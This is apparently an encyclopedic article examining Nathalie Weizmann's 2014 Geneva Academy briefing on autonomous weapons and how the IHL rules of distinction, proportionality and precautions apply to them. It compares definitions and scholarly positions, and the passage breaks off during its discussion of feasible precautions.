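# Nathalie Weizmann on Autonomous Weapons and the Rules of Distinction, Proportionality and Precautions

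## The 2014 briefing and the rules it applies

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Under the broadest definitions, navies have had such weapons since 1980, mostly guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Whether a commander may lawfully use one in war depends mainly on international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, which limits how the parties to a conflict may fight.

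In November 2014 the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights published Academy Briefing No. 8, a short legal study of autonomous weapons by the lawyer Nathalie Weizmann. Human Rights Watch had already called for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons" in *Losing Humanity* (2012), and the legal scholar Michael Schmitt had replied that such weapons were not unlawful in themselves. In 2014 states also began to discuss them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Weizmann thinks an autonomous weapon might comply with international humanitarian law (IHL) in a simple setting with few or no civilians, but she doubts that it could in a complex and changing one.

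### Weizmann and her briefing

Before writing the briefing, Weizmann was a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes IHL and works to protect people in armed conflict. The issues she examined there included autonomous weapons. She wrote the briefing while at Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute. She later became a senior legal officer at OCHA, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian work, according to her Just Security profile, *Nathalie Weizmann*. Just Security is a legal website, and she is on its board of editors.

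Weizmann, a former ICRC lawyer, wrote the briefing in her personal capacity, so its analysis is not the ICRC's own. The catalogue entry for Weizmann and Costas Trascasas's *Autonomous weapon systems under international law* (2014) lists two authors and 27 pages. Weizmann did the research and writing, with contributions from Milena Costas Trascasas and support from the Swiss foreign ministry. The briefing came out of a wider project, described in the Geneva Academy's *Armed Drones and Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Law*. Stuart Casey-Maslen was the third member of the research team, and the Academy held an expert meeting on the subject with the UN's disarmament research institute. The briefing's length and timing suggest that it was intended for diplomats and government lawyers who were new to the subject.

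The briefing covers five areas of law:

- when one state may use force against another (*jus ad bellum*)
- the use of force in law enforcement
- IHL
- the duty of states to carry out a legal review of new weapons
- accountability when something goes wrong

The IHL analysis is in Section C, on pages 13 to 16. This is very little space for three difficult rules, and Weizmann uses much of it to report other lawyers' arguments, so readers have to distinguish her claims from theirs.

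Weizmann does not appear to have published anything on autonomous weapons since the 2014 briefing. Her closest later work is a chapter on armed drones and the law of armed conflict in *Drones and other unmanned weapons systems under international law* (Casey-Maslen, Homayounnejad and colleagues, 2018). Maziar Homayounnejad wrote that book's chapter on fully autonomous weapons and distinction. Maya Brehm wrote the Academy's next briefing on autonomous weapons, in May 2017, according to the Geneva Academy's *Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Humanitarian and Human Rights Law*. The four pages from 2014 therefore appear to be Weizmann's full published view of how the targeting rules apply to these weapons.

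### The three rules

IHL applies once an armed conflict exists, and it binds every party regardless of who started the fighting. The main written rules on targeting are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. It still accepts the core of these rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

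**Distinction** is the rule that attackers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Article 48 gives the parties to a conflict the basic duty to distinguish between the two at all times. Article 51 protects civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. It also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective and those using weapons that cannot be directed at one. Article 52 protects civilian objects and defines a military objective as an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite advantage at the time.

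**Proportionality** matters because an attack on a lawful target can still kill civilians. IHL does not forbid all such harm, but under Article 51(5)(b) an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Because both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, a commander who reasonably expected little harm does not break the rule if the harm turns out to be great, while one who expected excessive harm breaks it even if nobody dies.

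Article 57 covers **precautions in attack**. Armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians in all their operations. The people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm, and refrain from attacking if they expect that harm to be excessive. Attackers must call off or pause an attack once it is clear that the target is not a lawful one or that the harm would be disproportionate. Where circumstances permit, they must warn civilians whom the attack may affect.

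An attack has to satisfy all three rules. Suppose an enemy radar station stands beside a clinic. The radar is a military objective, so distinction permits an attack on it. Proportionality may still rule the attack out if the likely deaths in the clinic outweigh what the attacker gains by disabling the radar. If the attack is proportionate, the commander still has to ask whether a smaller bomb, or a strike when the clinic is empty, would disable the radar just as well.

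### Four definitions of an autonomous weapon

Nearly everyone in this debate starts from the idea of a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, but they disagree about human supervision of it.

Weizmann considers only weapons that select and engage targets "without a human override", meaning that no person can stop or cancel an attack once the weapon has begun it. She therefore excludes weapons that a person can stop, even if they otherwise operate on their own.

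The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) uses a broader definition. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once someone has activated it, can select and attack targets without "further intervention by a human operator". The next sentence of the definition expressly includes human-supervised systems, whose operators can override them. Weizmann quotes only the first sentence, so someone who knew only her briefing could think the American definition closer to hers than it is. The Department replaced the directive in 2023 and dropped the word "human" before "operator". The change is smaller than it looks because the new text defines an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out. The new definition still includes operator-supervised weapons, as shown by the wording quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development,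 fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

The override plays no part in the definition, but it does matter in American policy. Under the 2012 directive, forces could use human-supervised weapons to defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against sudden or massed attacks, provided the weapons did not select people as targets. An autonomous weapon without supervision needed approval from three of the Department's most senior officials, before development and again before fielding, unless it used only non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment.

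Human Rights Watch sorted robotic weapons into three groups in 2012. A weapon with a human "in the loop" fires only on a person's command. One with a human "on the loop" selects targets and fires by itself, but an operator supervises it and can override it. One with a human "out of the loop" acts with no human input. The organisation's "fully autonomous weapons" are those in the last group, plus any on-the-loop weapon whose supervision is so limited that it is effectively out of the loop. This category is close to Weizmann's but sets a stricter standard for overrides, since one that the operator has no time to use does not count. The organisation has since broadened its definition. *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human inputs.

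The ICRC takes roughly the same position. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (October 2025) defines an autonomous weapon by how it comes to fire. After a person activates it, its sensors pick up something in the surroundings, such as heat, movement, weight or a radar signal, and it applies force if the reading fits a general "target profile", such as the shape and speed of a type of military vehicle. It need not use artificial intelligence. The definition covers landmines, along with some loitering munitions (armed drones that circle over an area until they find something to strike) and the close-in guns that defend ships. It excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target someone has already chosen, as well as software that only advises a human. A weapon that meets the definition counts as autonomous whether or not a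 person supervises it.

### The Phalanx gun

The Phalanx is a good test of these definitions because there is no dispute about what it does. The US Navy first installed this 20 mm gun on a ship in 1980 to destroy anti-ship missiles and threatening aircraft in the last seconds before they hit. It fires 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute. According to the Navy, it autonomously searches for threats, evaluates, tracks and engages them, and then assesses whether it has destroyed them. Human Rights Watch found that human involvement in systems of this kind amounts at most to accepting or overriding the computer's plan within seconds.

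The Department of Defense classes a supervised Phalanx as an autonomous weapon, of a kind that crewed ships may carry without special approval. The ICRC also counts it as autonomous. In 2012 Human Rights Watch called it "automatic", a step toward autonomy, relying on the roboticist Noel Sharkey's distinction between machines that run a pre-programmed sequence in a structured environment and machines that cope with an open one. Weizmann's definition also excludes the Phalanx, but because its operator can stop it. If the crew disabled the override, the gun would meet her definition without any change to its software.

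Sources therefore differ on whether autonomous weapons exist. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons "do not yet exist". The Geneva Academy wrote in *Autonomous weapon systems under international humanitarian and human rights law*, its account of the project that followed Weizmann's, that they do not yet exist "by some definitions". The ICRC, in an advocacy paper of June 2026, calls them "already a reality". New technology explains some of that change, but the Phalanx was at sea more than thirty years before the 2012 statement.

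The override test can also be hard to apply from the outside. Germany designed the Mantis gun system to protect its bases in Afghanistan, with automatic detection and engagement that the operator "only has to monitor". Human Rights Watch could not establish whether monitoring included the power to override, which under Weizmann's definition determines whether Mantis counts as autonomous. South Korea put its SGR-1 sentry robot on the border with North Korea for testing in 2010. The robot could not fire without a human command, but an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode. The ICRC's wording is easier to apply here, since it covers weapons that merely "have modes" of this kind. Nobody can override a landmine once it is in the ground, so Weizmann's definition, taken literally, might include the crudest weapon on the ICRC's list while excluding the Phalanx.

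Her narrower definition makes the legal test harder to pass, as the duty to cancel or suspend an attack shows. If an airliner strays towards a ship whose Phalanx is active, a supervisor who recognises it can stop the gun. Without an override, either the weapon must detect the mistake itself, or the commander must have been sure before activating it that no such mistake could arise. All the judgement that the three rules require has to happen before activation or inside the machine. Weizmann's doubts concern weapons without an override, so they do not automatically apply to a supervised gun on a warship, and decades of Phalanx use are weak evidence against them.

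An override may help little. Human Rights Watch cites the robotics writer Peter W. Singer, who says that operators of the land-based Phalanx, which US forces deployed in Iraq in 2005, have about half a second to overrule the machine and that few are willing to. People tend to trust an automated system even when they have evidence that it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. On these facts, the land-based gun may belong in Human Rights Watch's own category of weapons with only nominal supervision, although the organisation classed it as automatic. The line between having an override and lacking one is probably less sharp in practice than Weizmann's definition requires.

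The ICRC reported in 2025 that human operators still supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, and that forces generally use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians. But the ICRC (2026) sees a trend towards loosening those limits, with swarms and the use of AI in targeting adding to the pressure. The kind of weapons Weizmann wrote about may become more common than they were in 2014.

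The ICRC's 2025 paper lists autonomous weapons already in service and supports the list with a footnote citing pages 3 and 4 of Weizmann's briefing, the report of an ICRC expert meeting, and a website that tracks such weapons. Most of these existing systems have the override that would put them outside Weizmann's own definition.

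## Recognising lawful targets

Without an override, either the weapon or the commander who activates it has to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. Weizmann explains what this involves on pages 13 and 14 of the briefing. The legal questions about people are much harder than those about most military equipment.

### Objects

Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if attacking it offers a definite advantage at the time.

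A tank contributes to military action by its nature, and destroying it nearly always weakens the enemy, unless it is a burnt-out wreck or in a museum. A bridge or a house is normally a civilian object and meets the test only at certain times. The bridge may qualify when an enemy column is about to cross it, and the house while soldiers are firing from its windows. Once the soldiers have gone for good, the house is a civilian object again, although it looks the same from the air.

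A weapon's software can compare a tank's shape, heat or engine noise with a stored profile, but it cannot use a profile to determine whether a house is a military objective, because that depends on what people are doing inside.

The ICRC reached much the same view in 2025. A merchant ship is unlikely to set off a weapon that reacts to the signature of an enemy submarine, but a weapon meant for utility trucks taken over by soldiers could easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature.

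Lawyers also disagree about which objects are lawful targets. The US Navy's legal handbook includes things that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil exports, and many lawyers reject that. Michael Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, points out that the dispute is the same for autonomous weapons as for any others. But whoever chooses an autonomous weapon's target profiles has to decide the question before the weapon is activated.

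### People

Attackers may target an enemy state's soldiers at almost any time, even when they are asleep or retreating, unless they are medics, chaplains or hors de combat. Uniforms show who belongs to the armed forces, so a weapon that could reliably recognise uniforms would resolve one of the questions Weizmann raises.

Members of armed groups often wear no uniform. ICRC guidance from 2009 counts people as fighting members of such a group only if they have a "continuous combat function", meaning that their lasting role is to take a direct part in the fighting. A person who only cooks or recruits for the group remains a civilian. Establishing someone's role usually takes intelligence gathered over time, and a single look through a camera is rarely enough.

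Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the 2009 guidance, an act counts as direct participation if it meets all three of these criteria:

- **Harm:** the act is likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects.
- **Causation:** the act causes that harm directly, or is an integral part of a coordinated operation that does.
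- **Link to the conflict:** the act is designed to support one party to the detriment of another.

An example in the ICRC's 2025 paper shows how hard it can be to detect a link to the conflict. A person who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain remains a protected civilian, while one who steals them to take to the enemy becomes a lawful target for the duration of the act. A camera might record the same movements in both cases.

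Weizmann calls the three criteria controversial, and Schmitt published a critical analysis of the guidance in 2010. Critics often complain that the guidance lets attackers target an army's cook but not an armed group's. Software that followed the guidance would apply one reading of an unsettled rule.

Finally, the weapon must not attack anyone who is hors de combat. Under Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, this includes prisoners, people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and people whose wounds or sickness leave them unable to defend themselves. A soldier who was a lawful target can gain this protection within seconds. Protected people keep it as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape.

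### A tank and a market

A commander might send a weapon to find a tank on open ground or an armed person in a crowded market. The table sets out what a person or machine has to establish in each case before the weapon fires.

| Question | Tank on open ground | Armed person in a crowded market |
|---|---|---|
| What is it? | A tank, and not a tractor or a bulldozer | A rifle, and not a tool or a toy |
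| Whose is it, or who is it? | The enemy's, and not a friendly or captured tank | A soldier, a group's fighter, a police officer, a guard or another civilian |
| What is happening now? | The tank is still of military use | If the person is a civilian, he or she is taking a direct part in hostilities at this moment |
| Has anyone left the fight? | The crew is not surrendering | The person is not surrendering, wounded or helpless |
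| Who else is there? | Probably nobody | Possibly hundreds of civilians |

On open ground the commander can largely settle whether targets are lawful before activating the weapon, for instance if reconnaissance shows that only enemy armour is in the area. The weapon then needs to do little more than find a tank. Schmitt goes further, arguing that even a weapon with no ability to distinguish would be lawful against tanks in a remote desert, or if used on the high seas far from shipping routes. He compares such a weapon with the Scud missiles that Iraq launched in 1990–91. They were too inaccurate to fire at cities, but Iraq could lawfully have used them against troops in open desert. This is consistent with Weizmann's view that an autonomous weapon might comply with the law in a simple setting.

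In the market, the commander can settle very little in advance. Schmitt accepts that an anti-personnel weapon designed for cities would be unlawful in itself if it could not tell civilians from combatants. He and Weizmann therefore agree on what the law requires in the market, but he is more confident than she is that engineers can meet that requirement.

The same error rate also does more harm in the market, where few people are fighters. Suppose a recogniser is right 99% of the time about both fighters and civilians. Among 1,000 people, five of them fighters, it would flag about five fighters and ten civilians, so about two-thirds of the people it flagged would be civilians. On a plain where 95 of 100 vehicles were enemy tanks, a recogniser with the same accuracy would hardly ever flag the wrong vehicle. High accuracy in one setting is therefore a poor guide to a weapon's performance in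 another.

### The rule of doubt

Under Article 50, attackers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools, although lawyers disagree about whether it is customary law.

Weizmann takes the rule to require that an autonomous weapon recognise doubt and then hold fire. A programmer can make holding fire the default, so it is probably easier to build than recognising doubt. An image classifier that has to choose between "soldier" and "civilian" will put one of those labels on anything, including a person whose clothing is unlike any in its training data. It may also assign a high confidence score to a wrong answer.

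There is also the question of how much doubt is too much. On Schmitt's reading, slight doubt does not bar an attack. The test is whether a reasonable attacker in the same circumstances would hesitate, given the available information, the danger to friendly forces, the value of the target and the chance of another opportunity. Weizmann quotes his concession that an algorithm for this would be "hugely challenging" to develop. (The published essay has "highly challenging".)

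Schmitt still thinks it is possible in theory, and sketches how it might work:

1. The weapon's software gives a value to each piece of sensor data. Signs that the person is a child make it much less likely that the target is lawful, while a weapon in the person's hands, or a missile launch, makes it more likely.
2. The software combines these values into an overall likelihood that the target is lawful.
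3. Human operators set the level of doubt at which the weapon must refrain from attack, tolerating more doubt on a "hot" battlefield than in a fairly quiet area.

Schmitt admits that his examples are oversimplified and thinks setting the threshold is the harder part. If operators let the weapon fire despite an unreasonable amount of doubt, its attacks would be indiscriminate.

The proposal is most convincing where the relevant evidence is visible. It helps much less in the market, where an armed man may be a guard and an unarmed one may be directing mortar fire by telephone. The software could combine its sensor data perfectly and still lack the facts that determine whether either man is a lawful target. The ICRC goes further, arguing that these assessments cannot be reduced to numbers for a target profile at all. That seems about right for the guard, but too strong for a child who is plainly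 unarmed.

Weizmann also draws on William Boothby, a former British air force lawyer, who argues that a machine's limits do not excuse an attack that other available methods would have avoided. For example, an autonomous drone might mistake the market guard for a fighter because its camera cannot make out a badge. If the commander could have sent a crewed aircraft or a remotely piloted drone that would have shown the badge, the commander cannot defend the attack by saying that the autonomous drone performed as well as its camera allowed.

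Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, makes an argument that defenders of these weapons sometimes use. It relies on the Rendulic Rule, which comes from a war crimes trial after the Second World War. Under this rule, courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. A pilot who strafes a trench cannot see who is wounded as well as an infantryman standing in it, and the law does not require the pilot to. Wood applies the same reasoning to autonomous weapons with poor sensors. This is fair enough when nothing better is available, but under Boothby's argument, a commander cannot choose the weapon with the worst view and then plead ignorance.

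### Reading intentions

In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch argued that a fully autonomous weapon would lack what people use to judge another person's intentions. It gave the example of a frightened mother who runs towards a soldier, shouting at her two children to stop playing with toy guns. A human soldier could understand her fear and see that the game was harmless, but a machine might detect only two armed people and a third running at it.

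Schmitt replied that human forces already attack without reading anyone's emotions. Fighter pilots fire missiles at aircraft far beyond visual range, and nobody seriously argues that those missiles are unlawful in themselves. He added that people misread what they see. In 1994 American F-15 pilots looked at two US Army Black Hawk helicopters from close range over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing.

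These cases show that human judgement is an easy standard to meet in some situations. But all three concern aircraft, which sensors can identify partly by speed, course and radio signals, and none resembles the case of the mother and her children. The *Vincennes* computers had the airliner's altitude right, but that is not the same as recognising an airliner. Schmitt's reply therefore refutes the claim that a lawful attack always requires insight into human feelings, but it has little bearing on the market case.

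The arguments over whether machines can recognise surrender are more evenly balanced. Wood points out that the law protects people who *clearly express* an intention to surrender, so attackers do not have to guess at unexpressed intentions. Wood thinks machines can reliably recognise patterns such as soldiers laying down their arms and raising their hands. The ICRC considers the signals less uniform. Some states, including France and Belgium, treat a white flag as surrender, while others, including the United States and Canada, treat it only as a wish to negotiate. A sensor might also mistake a soldier putting down a rifle and raising both hands for one about to shoulder it. The ICRC warns that if an army used many autonomous weapons at once and they could not recognise surrender, the result might violate the ban on fighting in a way that leaves no survivors.

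For conflicts without uniforms, Wood suggests the cautious rule of treating everyone as a civilian until they do something violent, such as aiming a weapon at friendly forces. An autonomous weapon would then judge people by their visible conduct rather than their status, as human soldiers often have to. It would not attack the armed person in the market while the rifle stayed on their shoulder. Wood acknowledges that it would also miss lookouts, people carrying supplies to fighters and many of those who plant roadside bombs. An army might well find such a weapon too passive to be worth using.

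### Whether distinction can support a ban

Wood argues more broadly that distinction governs how people use weapons. An autonomous weapon that fails in one place may be lawful in another, so the rule cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future systems. Schmitt had made a similar distinction in 2013 between weapons that are unlawful in themselves and unlawful uses of lawful weapons.

Wood tests this on an imaginary enemy headquarters in a city. Between five and ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries, usually work there among the soldiers. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone would recognise the soldiers by their combat dress, but it would probably also shoot three to five civilians, because its software sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood argues that if the bomb is lawful, so is the drone, because in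 both cases the commander directs the attack at the headquarters and expects some civilians to die, and the drone kills fewer of them.

Wood considers the objection that using the drone violates Article 51, which forbids making civilians the object of attack. The bomb kills a cleaner who happens to be near the target, whereas the drone selects the cleaner *as* a target. Wood answers that a drone is not an agent, so only the commander can "attack" anyone in the legal sense, and the commander is attacking the headquarters.

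This answer depends on treating the whole mission as one attack. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ, but holds that there is a separate attack each time an autonomous weapon selects and engages a person or object, that each attack begins at activation, and that each must comply with the law. On that view, the shot at the cleaner must itself be lawful, and it is hard to see how it could be when the commander expected the drone to mistake cleaners for soldiers. The ICRC's reading seems closer to the wording of Article 51, but Wood is right that it can lead to the uncomfortable result that the commander may use the bomb but not the less deadly drone.

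The ICRC's concern is also wider than a machine's eyesight. The people who activate an autonomous weapon do not know exactly who or what will trigger it, or when. They have to judge in advance the status of someone they have not seen, which is why the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using such weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violations. (Whether the law requires a human to make that judgement is a separate dispute.)

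Wood's argument works well against the claim in *Losing Humanity* that fully autonomous weapons as a class could not tell soldiers from civilians and so could not comply with the law. It has less force against the treaty proposals of 2025. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch both want a new treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and states can agree to ban a weapon that has some lawful uses, as many did with anti-personnel mines. Weizmann's conclusion fits Wood's framework fairly well, because it depends on the setting in which a commander uses the weapon.

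### Evidence from current weapons

Little public evidence from 2025 or 2026 shows how often fielded weapons recognise their targets correctly. Wood states that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform, and that some existing platforms can recognise gestures of surrender. But these capabilities don't show how often the machines make mistakes at night, in smoke or against an enemy in disguise. Human Rights Watch notes that companies sell software that they claim can identify weapons in live video. It doubts that such software can interpret context, such as a tone of voice or a facial expression, and warns that biased training data could cause errors that disproportionately affect marginalised groups. It does not think a machine is ever likely to read people as well as a person can.

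Test results would be of limited help because, according to the ICRC, hacking, false signals and deliberate deception make these weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. Forces have used them mostly against missiles, radars and warships, so even a complete set of combat records would probably contain few cases like the market. The public evidence is not enough to justify either Wood's confidence about uniforms and surrender or Human Rights Watch's prediction that machines will never match people.

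## Weighing civilian harm and taking precautions

An attack on a correctly identified enemy gun is still unlawful if the attacker should have expected it to kill too many civilians nearby. Weizmann discusses this proportionality rule on pages 14 and 15 of the briefing, and precautions in attack on pages 15 and 16.

Proportionality depends on the harm and the advantage that the attacker expected. To explain how courts judge those expectations, Weizmann uses the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whom the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted in 2003 over the sniping and shelling of civilians in Sarajevo. To assess proportionality, the tribunal asked whether a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. A commander who ignored reports of civilians near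 the target would fail this test.

### Estimating harm and weighing it

To apply the test, an attacker has to estimate the likely civilian harm and weigh it against the military advantage. Schmitt thinks software could make the estimate in much the same way as the US military's "collateral damage estimate methodology". This procedure predicts the number of civilian casualties from the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics of the attack, what nearby buildings are made of and how likely civilians are to be inside them. Because the procedure already relies heavily on algorithms, Schmitt expects an autonomous weapon's estimates would usually be no less reliable. If the weapon could not tell whether someone near the target was a lawful target, it would have to count that person as a civilian.

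This is plausible for harm from the blast, but less so for indirect harm. The ICRC holds that attackers must count all the civilian harm they can reasonably foresee, however distant in time or place. If a strike cuts the power to a water pumping station, people may fall ill weeks later, and a weapon's sensors would not detect any sign of this.

The American procedure sets the rank of the officer who must approve an attack, and the more casualties it predicts, the higher that rank. The officer, not the procedure, then judges whether the attack is proportionate. In an unplanned attack, a pilot or a commander on the ground often makes that judgment instead.

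Weighing is harder to automate than estimating because civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, point out that IHL has no accepted definition of "excessive", and that comparing the numbers of dead civilians and dead fighters is not enough to decide whether harm is excessive. The military advantage also changes with the circumstances. A strike that destroys a command post and kills five civilians gains more early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat. A tank that is firing on friendly troops is a more valuable target than one far from the front.

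Schmitt and Human Rights Watch hold different views on this weighing, though a reader could think they agree because Weizmann's footnote 86 cites both for its difficulty. Human Rights Watch concluded in 2012 that programmers could not reproduce in a robot the human thought processes that proportionality requires, and it called for a ban. Schmitt thought machines were unlikely to assess military advantage well in the near future, but he saw no obstacle in principle and opposed a ban. Both draw on the same ICRC commentary, which describes proportionality as a matter of "common sense and good faith" for commanders. Human Rights Watch takes this to mean that only a human can do the weighing, while Schmitt takes it to mean that the law does not demand a precise calculation.

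Schmitt proposes that people decide before launch how much civilian harm would be acceptable for a given type of target. The weapon then holds fire if its estimate is higher. Because the value of a target varies so much with the situation, he wants this threshold to be very conservative. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that one civilian per tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. A commander who thought even one death excessive would not use the weapon, unless operators could lower the number. Schmitt and Thurnher expect that later systems will probably adjust the threshold themselves, for instance by accepting more harm for a group of tanks than for a single one.

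With a fixed threshold, a person has already done the weighing, and the software only compares two numbers. Human Rights Watch's objection therefore has little force against fixed thresholds, although it applies fully to a weapon that adjusts its own threshold. However, the human judgement behind a fixed threshold may be out of date by the time the weapon fires.

### How long an assessment stays valid

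Weizmann argues that because of this difficulty, humans would have to assess proportionality before launching the weapon, and their assessment would have to stay valid throughout the deployment.

In an invented example, a commander launches a loitering munition at 06:00 that nobody can call back after launch. Its task is to search four square kilometres of farmland for up to an hour and destroy an enemy howitzer, which moves often. A reconnaissance drone has just found no civilians within two kilometres of the gun, so the commander expects no civilian deaths. At 06:40 a convoy of 12 vehicles carrying 60 displaced people stops beside the gun. At 06:45 the munition detects the gun and strikes it, killing 15 of the displaced people.

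The munition hit a lawful target, and the attack was proportionate on the facts at 06:00. If 15 deaths are excessive for one howitzer, whether the commander broke the rule depends, under the Galić standard, on what a reasonably well-informed person could have expected at launch. If nobody had used the road for weeks, the commander probably did not break the rule. If there were reports of people fleeing along the road from a nearby town, the commander had no good reason to think the assessment would hold for an hour.

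The law is less clear when a convoy is possible but unlikely. Suppose the commander puts the chance at one in ten. Multiplying 15 deaths by one in ten gives an average of 1.5, which might not be excessive for a howitzer. In its 2025 paper, the ICRC says users must ensure that every possible strike would comply with the law, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike. This leaves little room for averaging, and on this reading the commander may not launch. The rule is strict, since commanders accept some risk of surprises in any attack. But averaging would let an army launch ten such munitions while expecting one to hit a convoy.

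The ICRC allows more flexibility in assessing military advantage than in assessing civilian harm. Several states, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, hold that military advantage should be assessed for the attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that form part of the same assault, for example if loitering munitions destroy radars during an assault on an air-defence system. If the howitzer were one of several guns defending a bridge that the commander's troops were about to storm, the commander could take the wider assault into account. If the munition were simply searching for guns, each strike would need its own justification.

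Other weapons also leave a gap between launch and impact. A cruise missile can fly for an hour, but its user has normally chosen a particular target and can watch the area around it. The user of the munition knows only that it may strike somewhere within four square kilometres.

### Limits, thresholds and updates

The ICRC wants strict limits on how long an autonomous weapon operates and over how wide an area. In the example, a time limit would help most. A convoy travelling at 30 km/h was 20 km away at 06:00, far beyond the area the drone had checked. If the munition had only four minutes to find the gun, a convoy at that speed could cover only two kilometres, so the drone's check would have been enough. But with so little time, the munition might well fail to find a gun that moves often.

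A smaller search area would have made less difference. It would have kept the munition away from other roads and farms, but the convoy stopped right beside the gun.

A threshold of one civilian would have prevented the strike if the munition had detected the people in the convoy. But 60 people under canvas might register only as 12 trucks, which the software could mistake for the gun's supply vehicles. A more cautious rule would be to hold fire whenever an unidentified vehicle is within the blast radius. That would have saved the convoy, but artillery often has trucks nearby, so the munition might rarely attack anything.

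A threshold can also become too permissive during the flight. If the two sides agreed at 06:30 to a ceasefire starting at 07:00, destroying the gun would gain very little, and even one civilian death might be excessive. For this kind of reason, Marco Sassòli argues in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2014) that an autonomous weapon must receive constant updates on military advantage. Schmitt and Thurnher likewise suggest that operators could reprogram a weapon remotely while it is searching for targets.

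However, an operator who can lower the threshold for civilian harm to zero in mid-flight can stop any strike that the weapon's software predicts will harm civilians. That power is very close to the human override that Weizmann's definition of autonomous weapons excludes. Unless another machine sends the updates, this remedy works largely by turning an autonomous weapon, as she defines it, into a supervised one.

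Sassòli, a professor of international law in Geneva, is more optimistic than Weizmann about automating the weighing itself. He thinks targeting decisions do not require subjective value judgements that a machine could not make. Weizmann reports that he hopes the need to program these weapons would force states to agree on objective criteria for proportionality.

There is little sign of such agreement so far. SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute in Stockholm, found that the interpretation of IHL for autonomous weapons was still partly "unclear or disputed", and the ICRC wrote in 2025 that states still disagreed about what existing law requires. PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, rejected Sassòli's premise in a 2023 resolution, which held that proportionality judgements rest on values and interpretations of the situation "rather than on numbers or technical indicators".

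It is also unclear why programming would force states to agree, since each army can put its own numbers into its own weapons. Armies have a reason to keep those numbers secret, because an enemy who knew how many civilian deaths an army would accept to destroy a tank could protect the tank by keeping more civilians than that beside it. It is plausible, though, that programming would achieve a more modest version of Sassòli's hope by making each army decide in advance, and write down for its own lawyers, how much civilian harm it would accept.

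### The duties in Article 57

Even if an attack is proportionate, the attacker must take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm further. Article 57 assigns several of these duties, including verification and the choice of weapon, to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In the example, that means the commander and any staff who planned the strike. The table shows what each duty could involve.

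| Duty | What people can do before launch | What is left after launch, without an override |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the target | Confirm that the gun is real and in enemy hands | The munition has to match what it detects to the gun's profile |
| Choose weapons and tactics that spare civilians | Use a smaller warhead or a remotely piloted drone | Very little, unless the munition can vary how and when it strikes |
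| Choose the least harmful target | Attack the gun's ammunition supply on an empty road, if that would gain a similar advantage | The munition could choose the more isolated of two guns, if its software allowed for this |
| Warn civilians, if circumstances permit | Tell people to keep off the road | Usually nothing |
| Cancel or suspend the attack if it would be unlawful | Set the conditions in which the munition must hold fire | The munition has to detect the convoy and hold fire |

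The lack of an override matters most for the duty to cancel an attack. Article 57 requires attackers to cancel if it "becomes apparent" that an attack would be disproportionate, but it does not specify to whom this must be apparent. At 06:40, someone watching through the reconnaissance drone might see the convoy stop and be unable to cancel the attack.

The ICRC argues that instructions issued beforehand are not sufficient precautions, because the duty to cancel an attack continues after launch. It therefore wants designers to ensure that users can monitor an autonomous weapon and deactivate it in time. A weapon that does not allow this should have a mechanism that destroys or neutralises it, with a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its purpose. In the example, a timer that disabled the munition at the end of its hour would have acted 15 minutes too late.

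### What counts as feasible

Treaties under the CCW define feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. The commander might argue that the munition could not recognise displaced people, so checking for them was not feasible.

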